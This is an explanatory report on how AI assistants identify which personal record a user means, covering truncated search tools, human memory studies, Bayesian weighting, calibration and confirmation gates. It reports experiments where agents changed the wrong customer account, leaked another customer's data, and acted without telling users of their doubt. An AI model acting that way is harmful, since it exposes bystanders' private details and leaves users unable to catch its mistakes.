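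Adding "There is only one" to the reservation request had the opposite effect, raising the rate of acting from 65% to 78% among the 18 reliable models when the count showed two. Across all 31 models, the rise was about 7 points, which could be chance. GLM-4.7 changed the most. With the added sentence, the share of runs in which it opened the second record fell from 79% to 5%, and the share in which it acted rose from 9% to 95%. The three newest models again read both records every time and never acted.

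Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier models checked a claim against the record they were about to change, but accepted claims about other records without checking. The averages fit this explanation, but the experiment does not establish it, because the two sets of tasks also differed in wording and subject. If a folder holds an item, "It is empty" is certainly false, whereas the reservation on screen may still be the one the user wants. The researchers ruled out one simpler explanation by attaching the count to the reservation itself, as it was for the folder, and finding that the gap between counting and listing was still 34 to 40 points.

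A user who asks for Priya's contract might add "there's only the one" in good faith, having forgotten the lease and the draft. This could make a mistake more likely, at least with older models.

### Search tools that cut off their results

Zhao and colleagues had a Gemini model read the source code of 418 lookup tools to find out how often real tools conceal matches. Many of these tools connect to assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to outside tools and data. Outside the benchmarks, 211 of the tools limited how many results they returned, and 85 of those (40%) gave no sign that more might exist. In 73 of the 85, the underlying service supplied such a sign, but the code that passed its results to the assistant left it out.

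The researchers chose the tools by hand, so the 40% is not an estimate for all tools in use. Nearly all of the 85 returned at least ten records before cutting off the results, which would be enough to show A, B and C if nothing else matched. The cutoff is more likely to hide one of them in a large mailbox, where dozens of messages may contain the word "contract". Only four of the 418 tools clearly returned just the first of several matching records, so this condition, the starkest in the experiment, seems uncommon.

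All 82 benchmark tools that limited their results hid the limit, so a model can score well on such benchmarks without having to respond to a sign that its results are incomplete.

The Model Context Protocol leaves much of this to developers. Its *Pagination* (2026) describes how servers can return the results of list operations in pages. But Zhao and colleagues found that, in the protocol's June 2025 version, ordinary tool calls had no standard field for marking a result as partial.

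The wording of a search result can mislead a model even when the search works. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 matching documents for 1920, but the search tool fetched 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro results like this one in two wordings. The models misstated the archive's total in 62% of answers with the original wording, and in none when the wording gave the true total and the cut-off.

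Another tool in the archive reported searching a document's full text when it had scanned only the first million characters. When the search term appeared after that point, every answer based on the tool's wording wrongly stated or implied that the term was absent. Clearer wording reduced the share of such answers to 8%. The clearer versions sometimes also included instructions on what not to conclude, so the added facts alone may not explain the improvement.

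Having a second model check the answer did not solve the problem, because a checker that reads the same incomplete result is missing the same fact. Jeffries showed three checking models 30 false answers about search limits, totals and estimated values. All three accepted every answer when they saw the original tool output and rejected every answer when they saw the clearer output.

Jeffries also used coding agents to look for such faults in other software. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, they found that a tool for fetching attachments reported a message as "not found" if it was outside a limited window of recent history. The project has since accepted a fix. A fault like that could lead an assistant looking for last spring's contract to tell the user that the message does not exist when the tool had not searched far enough back.

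Marking each incomplete set of search results helps more than stating the limit in advance. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested 24 models on office tasks with a simulated inbox, calendar and customer database. Most of the searches returned at most five records, a limit given in the tools' descriptions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 98% of the tasks, but frontier models still occasionally mistook five calendar events for the complete set. When a tool with a limit of five returns exactly five results, an assistant should treat that as a warning that there may be more.

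An agent may not ask for more pages of results even when a tool offers them. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined session logs from software that passes tool results to coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. Some results were too long to deliver at once, but no agent in the logs asked for a second portion. The researchers observed this in one deployment and did not confirm it elsewhere.

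The newest models always opened the second reservation, which seems to conflict with this. But they saw one reservation and a count of two, so one was obviously missing and a single call would retrieve it. A coding search may return dozens of files, and the agent may find a usable one on the first page. Stopping there is reasonable when any suitable file will do, but a poor choice when the assistant needs to know whether another record also fits.

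Petrova and colleagues also tested whether the order of results mattered. They asked five models to pick the right file from a list that contained it. Accuracy changed by less than three points when they put that file at the top more often, because the models could usually find it anywhere in the list. For Priya's contract, getting A, B and C onto the first page may therefore matter more than their order.

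Tools can make incomplete results much harder to miss. In *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, every response includes the page number, the total number of pages and a marker showing whether there is more content. Its design rule is that "no tool ever silently truncates".

Such a rule is easy to apply when a search matches exact names, as it did for Sophia Silva. A search by similarity of meaning ranks all the user's records with no natural cutoff, so the number of matches depends on where the designer sets one. The assistant has to read down the list and decide whether a lease counts as a "contract". Noticing that more than one personal record fits is therefore likely to be harder than in the experiment, where both reservations were under the same name.

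### Looking first, then asking

Zhao and colleagues recommend looking up a claim when a read-only call can settle it, and asking the user otherwise. The assistant could handle Priya's contract as follows.

1. **Identify the claims.** The request assumes that a contract from last spring exists, that only one fits, and that the user knows only one Priya. The assistant can check all three by searching the files and the address book.
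2. **Check whether the results are complete.** A total larger than the number shown, a marker for further pages, or a list exactly as long as the tool's limit all suggest that records are missing. The assistant should fetch the next page or narrow the search.
3. **Look for another source if the tool shows only its best match.** Priya's messages are an obvious place to try. Reasoning longer about the same result cannot reveal a record that the tool left out.
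4. **Open the rivals.** Three similar file names say little about which documents are real alternatives. Opening them should show that B is a lease and that C is a draft of A, provided the tool displays the signature. If Priya's latest message asks for the signed services contract, this may settle the matter without a question.
5. **Ask about what remains.** The assistant should not ask whether the user has more than one contract, because the records have already answered that. If nothing in them shows which document Priya is supposed to receive, it should ask the user to choose between the services contract and the lease.

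## Judging which record the user probably means

Suppose the assistant has found and opened A, B and C, and nothing in Priya's messages shows which document she needs. The three records are still not equally likely. Many people would call B "the lease", and someone who wanted to send an unfinished draft would probably mention that it was a draft. An assistant can use observations like these to estimate how likely each record is. Users describe their records from memory, so the assistant also needs to know how much to trust each part of the description.

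### What people remember about their own records

In *A study of users documents memory for the design of personal information*, Blanc-Brude and Scapin (2005) visited 14 employees of INRIA, a French institute for computing research, in their offices. They chose 30 documents that the participants had used in their work, 21 electronic and 9 on paper. They first asked what came to mind about each document, then asked about 11 attributes, such as its name, its location and when the participant had last used it. The participants then looked for the documents, and the researchers compared the documents with the participants' descriptions.

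About 71% of unprompted descriptions covered what the document said or how it was organised, 25% mentioned something visual, such as a green cover, and 21% mentioned the type of document. People volunteered only about 1.5 attributes on average. When the researchers asked about each attribute on their list, participants had something to say about most of them, but their accuracy varied widely. The table leaves out answers that the researchers could not check and cases where the participant remembered nothing.

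| Attribute | Right (%) | Partly right (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type or format | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| Visual features | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Location | 36 | 32 | 32 |
| Title | 33 | 47 | 20 |
| Keywords | 32 | 68 | 0 |
| File name | 25 | 67 | 8 |
| Size | 15 | 31 | 54 |
| Time of last use | 5 | 48 | 48 |

Nearly half of the answers about time were wrong, even though the researchers counted a correct approximation, such as the right month, as partly right. Most of the errors were smaller than two months, although one reached six. A user who places a February contract in "last spring" is therefore making an ordinary mistake.

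For each document, people gave an average of 3.2 keywords that appeared in it and 1.2 that did not. A search that required every keyword to match would have missed 17 of the 25 documents whose keywords the researchers could check.

This was a small study, and *Exploring Memory Cues to Aid Information Retrieval from Personal LifeLog Archives* criticises it for relying mainly on a fixed list of attributes to prompt people's memories. An assistant's users choose which details to mention and may leave out the ones they are unsure of, so the clues in real requests could be more accurate than the table suggests, though we can't tell from the study by how much.

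In *Exploring Memory in Email Re-finding*, Elsweiler, Baillie and Ruthven (2008) gave 21 students and staff at the University of Strathclyde nine tasks each that involved finding information in their own old emails. After each task, participants reported what they had remembered before they started. The researchers accepted any memory precise enough to help with the search, such as "around Christmas time last year".

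| Last accessed | Topic (%) | Reason for the email (%) | Sender (%) | Rough time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a week | 91 | 89 | 96 | 71 |
| Within a month | 93 | 91 | 71 | 69 |
| Earlier | 80 | 82 | 57 | 57 |

Memory of the sender faded most, while participants usually still knew why someone had sent the message. Participants with larger mailboxes were less likely to remember the sender. The figures for topic are probably too high, because the researchers had to describe the information before participants could look for it. Participants also reported their memories after seeing the email, so they may have overestimated how much they had remembered.

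Someone who has forgotten the sender will usually leave the name out, which gives the assistant less to work with but doesn't mislead it. A wrong name or date can make the right record seem less likely. A longer description isn't necessarily better, either. *On Understanding the Relationship Between Recollection and Refinding*, a second analysis of the same experiment by Elsweiler, Baillie and Ruthven, found that remembering more details did not necessarily help people find the email.

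### Which clues deserve weight

People use names when they search their own material. In *Stuff I've Seen*, Dumais, Cutrell and colleagues (2003) gave Microsoft employees a tool that searched their email, files and visited web pages together. Over six weeks, 234 people made more than 8,200 searches. The searches averaged 1.6 words, and a quarter included someone's name.

The same employees often relied on time, sorting results by date in 5,037 searches and by relevance in 2,038. Sorting by date can help even when people remember dates poorly, as they did at INRIA. A user who misremembers a date by three weeks can scroll a little further and recognise the right item, whereas a strict date filter would have removed it.

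When people have forgotten a name, the details they give instead are sometimes false. *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,000 requests from a website where people ask others to identify a film they once saw. The requests described scenes and characters, but also where and when the person had watched the film, and they often expressed doubt. The paper cites an earlier analysis by Hagen and colleagues of 2,755 questions on Yahoo! Answers, in which 240 questions (about 9%) contained a false memory, such as the wrong actor. This rate may not apply to everyday requests, because people often turn to such sites after their own searches have failed.

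*Overview of the TREC 2024 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Bhargav and colleagues) describes tip-of-the-tongue requests as especially difficult for existing search systems. The track, a shared test for researchers, extended the problem from films to three domains. *NTCIR-19 Tip of the Tongue Task Introduction* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues), which presents a later test, still describes existing systems as ineffective at handling these requests.

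In the 2021 study, search systems could use descriptions of a film but not of the occasion on which someone had watched it, because film databases don't record that occasion. A personal assistant with access to the user's calendar can use such details, for example to look up "the contract I signed the day before we flew to Lisbon".

These studies suggest giving most weight to what a record is about, why the user needed it and who was involved. The type of document is also a strong clue, since people at INRIA rarely got it wrong. A rough time helps if the assistant allows for an error of a month or two, but it should get less weight if the user sounds unsure, as in "I think it was spring". Exact titles, folders and remembered wording are more useful for supporting a record that matches than for ruling out one that doesn't. If the user mentions an "indemnity clause" and only A has one, that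 favours A. If the clause in A has a different name, the assistant shouldn't rule A out, because the user may have misremembered the name.

The user names "Priya" to say who should receive the contract now, so they don't have to remember her as a detail of it. They are unlikely to be mistaken about which Priya they mean, but the assistant may pick the wrong one from the address book.

### Combining the clues with Bayes' rule

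Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. The assistant starts with a prior, the probability that the user means a record before it considers the wording. It multiplies this by the likelihood of each clue, which is the chance that someone who meant that record would have said what the user said. Finally, it divides by the total for all the records, so that the results add up to 1. For a record *r*:

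*P(r | clues) = P(r) × P(clue 1 | r) × P(clue 2 | r) × … ÷ total for all records*

In the example, the three records have equal priors of 1/3. The likelihoods are invented, but each has a reason. People usually call a lease a lease, so the likelihood of "contract" given B is only 0.3. The user has worked with Priya mainly on services, so she is a more likely recipient of the signed contract than of the lease or an old draft.

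| | A, signed contract | B, lease | C, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Contract" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Last spring" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Priya" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product | 0.405 | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| Probability | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.585, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. The equal priors cancel out. A is the most likely record, but the assistant would still be wrong about three times in ten if it sent A in every case like this.

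The ratio between two likelihoods shows how well a clue distinguishes two records. Between A and C, "Priya" favours A by 2 to 1 and "contract" by 1.5 to 1. "Last spring" matches A well but favours it by only 1.125 to 1, because both documents date from that season. Multiplied together, the three ratios make A about 3.4 times as likely as C.

Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that each clue adds new information. Suppose the user had written "the contract for the consulting work" and Priya was their contact for that work. Both clues would point to A for much the same reason. If each favoured A over C by 2 to 1, multiplying them would give 4 to 1, even though the second clue adds little to the first. A long description can therefore make an assistant overconfident.

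### What one wrong date can do

In a variant of the example, the parties signed A on 20 February, but the user remembers it as a spring contract because the work began in April. An assistant that assumes the user remembers the date correctly would give "last spring" a likelihood of zero if the user means A. An assistant that allows for ordinary memory errors might give it 0.3.

| A's date and how the assistant treats it | A | B | C |
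|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in spring | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Signed in February, date treated as certain | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Signed in February, date treated as fallible | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

In the second row, the assistant has ruled out the right record, A, and favours the unsigned draft by two to one. No further clue can make A a candidate again, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. In the third row, A and C are much closer, which fairly reflects what the assistant knows. A strict date filter in the search has the same effect as the second row.

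The calculation also covers only the three listed records, but the user may mean one the assistant hasn't found. The assistant should reserve some probability for that. If it reserves 20%, and the user's words would fit the missing record about as well as they fit the listed ones on average, the probability of A falls from 0.69 to 0.55. The right amount to reserve depends on how often the search misses records of that kind. Records that never existed probably shouldn't account for most of it. In the Strathclyde experiment, only one participant had deleted the email a task required, although the researchers had designed the tasks around emails that people were likely to have received.

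### When recency or habit is a fair prior

Equal priors ignore the fact that people return to some records more often than others. In the study by Dumais and colleagues, 22% of the items that people opened from their search results were at most a week old and 46% at most a month old. A few were as much as eight years old. For items from the previous month, the number opened fell with age *d*, in days, roughly as

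*number opened ∝ d^(−0.68)*

By this formula, an item three days old is about 4.8 times as likely to be the one the user wants as an item 30 days old, if the user has about as many items of each age. That could be a reasonable prior for a bare request such as "send Priya the contract". The formula fits only the most recent month, so an assistant shouldn't use it to compare records from different years.

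Recency is a poor prior when the user has already said when the record is from. In the earlier case, the user reopens draft C in June and saves it again. If that was three days ago and A and B haven't changed for 30 days, multiplying C's score by 4.8 for recency raises its probability from 0.21 to 0.55 and lowers A's from 0.69 to 0.39. The assistant would then favour C because of an edit that has nothing to do with Priya.

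Habit is the most reliable guide when the user is repeating the same kind of choice. If they have booked one restaurant for 18 of their last 20 dinners out, a prior of about 0.9 that they mean it by "my usual restaurant" is reasonable. One previous booking is much weaker evidence. A common correction adds one imaginary booking for each option, so a single booking at one of two restaurants gives that restaurant a prior of 2/3 instead of certainty. The history should also consist of the user's own choices in similar circumstances. Team lunches that a colleague arranged are weak evidence of where the user likes to take their family.

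An assistant must also be careful about learning from its own guesses. If it silently sends A and the user doesn't notice a mistake, the message becomes part of the user's history, and the assistant may later treat it as evidence that the user prefers A. Only choices the user made or confirmed should count towards a habit.

### Why a similarity score is not a probability

A search tool scores each record by how closely its text matches the text of the request. The score doesn't reflect the user's habits or the reliability of their memory, and the candidates' scores need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean there is an 82% chance that the user means that record.

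Software can force the scores to add up to 1 with a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive shares:

*share of r = exp(s(r)/T) ÷ sum of exp(s/T) over all records*

Here *s* is the similarity and *T*, the temperature, controls how sharply the shares differ. Suppose A scores 0.82, C scores 0.81 and B scores 0.70. With a temperature of 1, their shares are 35%, 34% and 31%. With a temperature of 0.02, they are 62%, 38% and almost nothing. Both sets of percentages come from the same search results, and the scores don't show which set is right. To choose the temperature, a developer needs past requests for which someone knows what the user meant.

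The gap between the first and second scores is a simpler signal, which the assistant can obtain without extra calls to a model. A small gap suggests that two records fit about equally well. This doesn't always mean the assistant should ask, since two identical copies of A would have no gap and sending either one would be fine. A large gap can also be misleading, since the right record may be a photographed page that scores low only because its text entry is poor.

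A language model can also calculate how probable a piece of text is, such as the words of the request given a particular record. In principle, this is the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires. But Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that these probabilities are often sensitive to irrelevant features such as typos and text length. A record could therefore seem less probable just because its title is long.

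### Asking the model more than once

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times. Its answers can differ because language models choose their words partly at random. If a model picks A in seven of ten runs, C in two and B in one, the assistant can treat those shares as rough probabilities. Ten runs give only a coarse estimate, since a model that picks A 70% of the time in the long run has about a 15% chance of picking it five times or fewer in ten runs.

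*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, May 2026) takes this further with a method called Belief-Augmented Generation. The model first produces ten answers to a question, then reads them all and decides whether to answer, ask for clarification or abstain. It is instructed to ask the user if the answers address different interpretations of the question, and to abstain if they share an interpretation but contradict one another on the facts.

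One of their test questions is who the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is. The answer is Merry Clayton for the recording and Lisa Fischer for the tours, so an assistant whose answers include both names should ask whether the user means the recording or the tours. With private records, the equivalent would be answers that include both A and C.

The researchers tested six models on 1,832 questions that people had typed into Google, about 59% of them ambiguous. For each ambiguous question, the researchers chose one meaning, and the model had to answer that one. When the model asked for clarification, another model played the user. The researchers compared answering directly, choosing a strategy from instructions alone, and choosing one after reading the ten answers, with three versions of the prompt for the last.

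| Model | Direct answer (%) | Instructions alone (%) | With ten answers, three prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9 | 41.5 | 41.7–44.7 |
| OLMo2-13B | 45.3 | 46.8 | 54.9–55.6 |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7 | 29.5 | 39.8–52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 34.6 | 40.8–60.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 58.8–63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 67.4 | 68.4–69.8 |

Reading the ten answers helped every model, but the percentages in the table leave out questions on which the model abstained, so a model can raise its score by declining the hard ones. For the Qwen3 models, abstaining accounted for most of the gain. The prompt also mattered a great deal, as Qwen3-8B scored almost 20 points higher with the best version than with the worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the six, got most of its improvement from the instructions alone, and the ten answers added at most 2.4 points. All six models are now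 old or small, so the results don't show how much a current frontier model would gain.

The models also had trouble distinguishing when to ask from when to abstain. This matters for private records because a user can say which of two contracts they mean but can't supply a fact they have forgotten.

A deeper weakness of repeated sampling is that it measures how consistently the model chooses, which may have little to do with what the user meant. Baan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes assume one prominent reading so strongly that they ignore a clarification. A model might choose record A all ten times because its file name contains the word "contract". The agreement would look like certainty, even though all ten answers rest on the same superficial clue.

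### Stated confidence and weighted hypotheses

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is, which takes one extra sentence in the prompt and works with any model. But the model generates "90%" the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that it will be right nine times out of ten when it gives that figure. Models can also misjudge uncertainty in both directions. In Su and Cardie's tests, for example, they labeled many clear questions ambiguous. Asking for a probability for each record, and for the possibility that the search missed the right one, at least makes the model consider the alternatives before choosing A.

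Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a more structured method. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The system turns the scores into weights. After every message, it can update the weights, drop hypotheses that no longer fit, and add new ones. This approximates Bayes' rule without a complete list of everything a user might want, which would be impossible to write.

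For Priya's contract, the hypotheses could be her possible reasons for needing it. She may need the signed contract to approve a payment, the draft to check how its wording changed, or the lease because she is helping the user with the flat. The assistant can look for signs of each reason in recent messages. If the user then says that the document is for work, the assistant can rule out B, the lease. The probabilities in the earlier example become 0.77 for A and 0.23 for C, which keeps their ratio the same because both are work documents.

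The method depends on which hypotheses the model generates. If it never includes the possibility that Priya wants the draft, that possibility adds no weight to C. The weights are also the model's own estimates, so they can be wrong. But a developer can read the hypotheses and see that the assistant missed a possible reason, which they couldn't tell from a single figure like "90%".

### Checking the probabilities

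However an assistant estimates these probabilities, they are useful only if well calibrated, meaning that they closely match how often the assistant is right. If a well-calibrated assistant gives its chosen record a 70% probability in each of a hundred requests, it should be right in about 70 of them.

To measure how well an assistant's confidence matches its accuracy, developers group requests by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. For example, an assistant might be 90% confident on 100 requests but choose the right record for only 75, and 60% confident on another 100 and choose the right record for 60. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 7.5 points. A simple remedy would be to treat a stated 90% as 75%.

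To be useful, an assistant's probabilities need to be both well calibrated and higher for right records than for wrong ones. If every request had three candidates and the assistant always gave each of them a probability of one third, it could be perfectly calibrated without helping to choose between them.

Baan and colleagues report that reading the ten answers made a model more likely to answer when its samples agreed and to hold back when they didn't. This faithfulness to the model's own uncertainty is weaker than calibration, because the samples can agree on something false. The finding also concerns questions about public facts, not private records.

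For private records, the main difficulty is finding out whether the assistant chose the right one. Users will correct some mistakes but may never notice others, particularly if the assistant sent a plausible file without naming it. If developers count every uncorrected guess as a success, the assistant will look better calibrated than it is. Cases where the user picked from a list are more reliable evidence, but they come mostly from requests the assistant treated as difficult, so they may be of little use for judging its accuracy on requests it treated as easy.

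### Returning a set of candidates

Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide how many candidates to keep, rather than relying on a single probability. The resulting set should contain the right candidate at a chosen rate. In 2023, Ren and colleagues applied it to robots that took instructions from people. A language model scored several possible next steps, and the robot asked for help if more than one remained in the set.

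The method needs past requests for which someone knows the right record. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each past request, subtract the probability that the assistant gave to the right record from 1. The result is large when the assistant did badly.
2. Sort the results from smallest to largest. With *n* past requests and a permitted miss rate *α*, find the value at position *(n + 1)(1 − α)*, rounded up. Call it *q*.
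3. For a new request, keep every record whose probability is at least *1 − q*.

With 99 past requests and a permitted miss rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th smallest value. If *q* is 0.85, the assistant keeps every record with a probability of at least 0.15, so it keeps A (0.69) and C (0.21) but drops B (0.10). With a permitted miss rate of 5%, *q* is the 95th smallest value. If that is 0.92, the cutoff is 0.08 and the assistant keeps all three records.

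The guarantee holds if the new request is of the same kind as the past ones, because its value is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined list. The value therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than *q*, in which case the right record is in the set. This is true even if the assistant's probabilities are inaccurate, though poor probabilities make the sets larger.

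The guarantee is an average over all requests. An assistant could include the right record 98% of the time for restaurants and 70% of the time for contracts and still reach 90% overall. The rate can also fall if users start making different kinds of requests or if a developer changes the search tool. A new user is unlikely to supply a hundred requests with confirmed answers, so developers would probably have to use data from other people, whose files and habits differ.

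A set also can't contain a record that the search missed. Even the linked search described earlier found none of the needed records for about one in eight ATM-Bench questions, so no rule for choosing among its results could reach 90% there. A developer who wants that rate has to improve the search or count a miss as covered when the assistant keeps "none of these" as an option.

For Priya's contract, a set containing A and C is more useful than a statement that A is 69% likely. The assistant can see from the set that it can put the lease aside for now and that it is only unsure whether the user wants the signed contract or the draft. Whether it should ask depends on how much harm sending the wrong one would do.

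## What a wrong record costs, and what a question costs

If the assistant picks the wrong contract, the harm depends mostly on what it does next. Opening draft C on the user's screen wastes a few seconds, while emailing C to Priya could reopen a negotiation. Asking first avoids some of these errors, but it takes the user's time and attention, and sometimes the user can't answer.

### Four ways to use a wrong record

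An assistant can misuse a record in at least four ways, listed here roughly from least to most harmful.

| What the assistant does | Example | Who might notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the user the wrong record | It opens C instead of A. | The user, almost at once | Ask again |
| Answers from it without naming it | It gives the notice period in C as the one the user agreed to. | Possibly nobody | Undo whatever the user did because of the answer |
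| Edits or deletes it | It deletes A as "the old draft". | The user, on next needing A | Restore the file, if a copy survives |
| Sends it to someone else | It sends Priya B, the lease. | Priya, on opening it | None once she has read it |

Users can easily miss that an answer came from the wrong record. Suppose draft C requires 30 days' notice, but the parties changed this to 60 days in A. The user asks how much notice they have to give under the contract from last spring, and the assistant replies "30 days". The answer sounds plausible and comes from a real document, and the user can't check it from memory because they asked after forgetting the terms. The missing signature might reveal the mistake if C were open on the screen, but the reply doesn't mention it. The user may learn of the mistake only when the client objects that the notice came a month late. If the assistant had said that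 the figure came from an unsigned draft, the user could have questioned it immediately.

When an assistant edits or deletes a file, the harm depends on whether the user can reverse the change and knows that they need to. Zhao and colleagues repeated some of their ambiguous requests with 13 of the earlier models, but made the action reversible and added a tool to restore the record. Some models then acted more often, but they rarely told the user about the doubt. Of the 12 models that acted when the search showed one record but gave a count of two, 11 mentioned the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

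The assistant may send the wrong document to the right Priya, or the right document to the wrong Priya. The lease would reveal the user's home address and rent and, if the user shares the flat, the details of another tenant who had no part in the request. The draft might contain prices that the parties later changed, or comments the user never meant Priya to see.

The order is only a rough guide, because sending a colleague the wrong lunch menu does less harm than deleting the only copy of a signed contract. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) ranks actions somewhat differently, with reading as low risk, drafting as medium, sending, sharing and updating as high, and deleting, cancelling and closing as critical. For private files, sending often seems worse than deleting, because many storage services keep deleted files for a while, but nobody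 can make Priya forget what she has read. The scale also has no separate level for answering from an unnamed record, which would presumably count as reading and so be rated too low.

### The right tool and the wrong target

Suresh Babu and Indukuri call it an "entity binding failure" when an assistant chooses the right tool but applies it to the wrong person, file or event. For example, an assistant asked to "email Alex about the launch" may email the wrong Alex. A test that checks only whether the assistant called the right tool would count this as a success.

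The study created 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking, and ran each with five models and six methods, for 1,800 runs in total. No run used the wrong tool. Four of the methods required the model to act, and with these the model acted on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. One of the four first retrieved a list of candidates for the model to choose from, but this led to as many errors as acting directly.

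The other two methods add a gate, which checks the target after the model has chosen a tool and before the tool runs:

1. List what the tool needs. An email needs a recipient and may also have an attachment.
2. Search for candidates for each person or thing the user mentioned, and keep every plausible one.
3. Score each candidate from 0 to 1 for how well it fits. The best candidate passes only if its score is above a threshold *τ* and exceeds the second-best score by more than a margin *δ*:

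   *s(best) > τ* and *s(best) − s(second) > δ*

4. If everything the tool needs has passed, run the tool. Otherwise, ask the user or hold back.

The stricter version also has to record the evidence for each choice. The earlier estimates for Priya's contract were 0.69 for A and 0.21 for C. A threshold of 0.6 and a margin of 0.3 would let the assistant send A, but a threshold of 0.8 would stop it. In the experiment, the researchers implemented the rule through instructions to the model and did not calibrate the scores. They also list attachments as optional for the email tool, so a developer would have to make the gate check the attachment whenever the user asks for one.

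| Method | Wrong target (%) | Completed correctly (%) | Asked or held back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 26.0 | 74.0 | 0 |
| Retrieve candidates, then act | 26.0 | 74.0 | 0 |
| Gate | 0 | 31.7 | 68.3 |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 0 | 26.0 | 74.0 |

The simpler gate prevented every wrong action, but it completed far fewer tasks correctly than acting directly did, about 1.6 fewer for each wrong action it prevented.

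Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that neither gate asked unnecessary questions, but they checked this only on tasks with a single plausible candidate. Their success rates imply that the records could not settle about five of the 60 tasks. The simpler gate stopped in 68.3% of runs, and those tasks account for 8.3 points of that. The other 60 points come from runs where the records identified the right target, according to the researchers' own labels. An assistant with this gate would regularly ask the user about things it could have worked out.

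The 26% error rate is also hard to interpret. On the truly ambiguous tasks, any action counted as wrong, so a method that had to act always failed. Acting directly also failed in every run of the calendar tasks that depended on time, where models often moved an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch itself. Since this happened with all five models, the way the researchers wrote the tasks may be part of the cause. No method chose the wrong version of a document, which is encouraging for telling A from C, but the test included few such tasks.

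The researchers describe the test as diagnostic and say its rates are not estimates of how often deployed assistants make mistakes. They built the tasks around confusable records and studied single actions, so the models had no later step in which to notice and correct a mistake. They also did not test whether people found the gate's questions clear or tiresome.

### Two customers with the same name

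Zhao and colleagues studied longer conversations, in which an agent could question the customer before acting. They used tau-bench, a standard test in which an agent handles requests from an invented shop's customers, such as cancelling orders or changing delivery addresses. In 87 of its tasks, the customer can identify themselves by name and zip code. No two of the shop's 500 customers shared both, so the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the first. Another language model played the customer. Thirteen earlier models each ran all 87 tasks, giving 1,131 conversations for each setting.

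The shop's original lookup returns the first customer who matches. When the wrong customer came first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, in most cases without questioning the account beforehand. When the right customer came first, agents never changed the wrong account. Whether an agent cancelled someone's order by mistake therefore depended on the sequence in which the shop stored its customers.

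The researchers also measured leaks, in which an agent's message repeated something found only in the other customer's records, such as an order number or email address. They counted separately any message that named the other customer's street. The table covers conversations in which the customer could give their own street address if asked. All figures are percentages.

| What the lookup returns | Changed wrong account | Leaked data | Named other street | Task completed |
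|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one such customer exists | – | – | – | 66.0 |
| First match, other customer first | 25.8 | 92.0 | 28.1 | 11.8 |
| First match, average of both orders | 12.9 | 46.0 | 14.2 | 38.4 |
| Both customers, average of both orders | 4.2 | 30.1 | 11.1 | 54.9 |
| Both, with partly masked streets, average of both orders | 0.9 | 7.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Nobody until the street matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

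Having the lookup return both customers prevented most of the wrong changes. But agents usually read both profiles to tell the accounts apart, and then leaked details in nearly a third of conversations. In a parallel set of runs with this lookup and the original customer instructions, even among conversations where the agent completed the task, almost two in five included a leak.

The masked lookup hid part of the house number but showed the street name, as in "7** Elm Avenue" and "7** Broadway". Agents rarely needed to open the other profile, but many read both streets aloud so that the customer could choose. The mask prevented most leaks of full details, but it led agents to reveal where the other customer lived much more often.

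The last lookup, a street check, reports that two customers match and requires a street address. It returns an account only if the address matches one of them. The agent never sees the other account, so the zeros follow from the design. The informative result is the completion rate, which stayed about the same as with one customer. The check depends on the customer knowing the address and telling the truth. Someone else could also know the address, so the researchers say a real service would need to authenticate the customer as well.

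For private records, a full list is usually safer than it was for the shop. A, B and C all belong to the user, who is entitled to see them. Other people may not be. If the assistant asked Priya whether she wanted the services contract or the lease for the flat, she would learn about the lease. A speaker in a shared kitchen could cause a similar leak by reading the options aloud.

An assistant could also adapt the street check by attaching a file only when a detail from the user fits just one candidate. People misremember file names far more often than their own address, so the purpose of the contract or the name of the other party would probably make a better check than the file name.

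### When people make the same mistake

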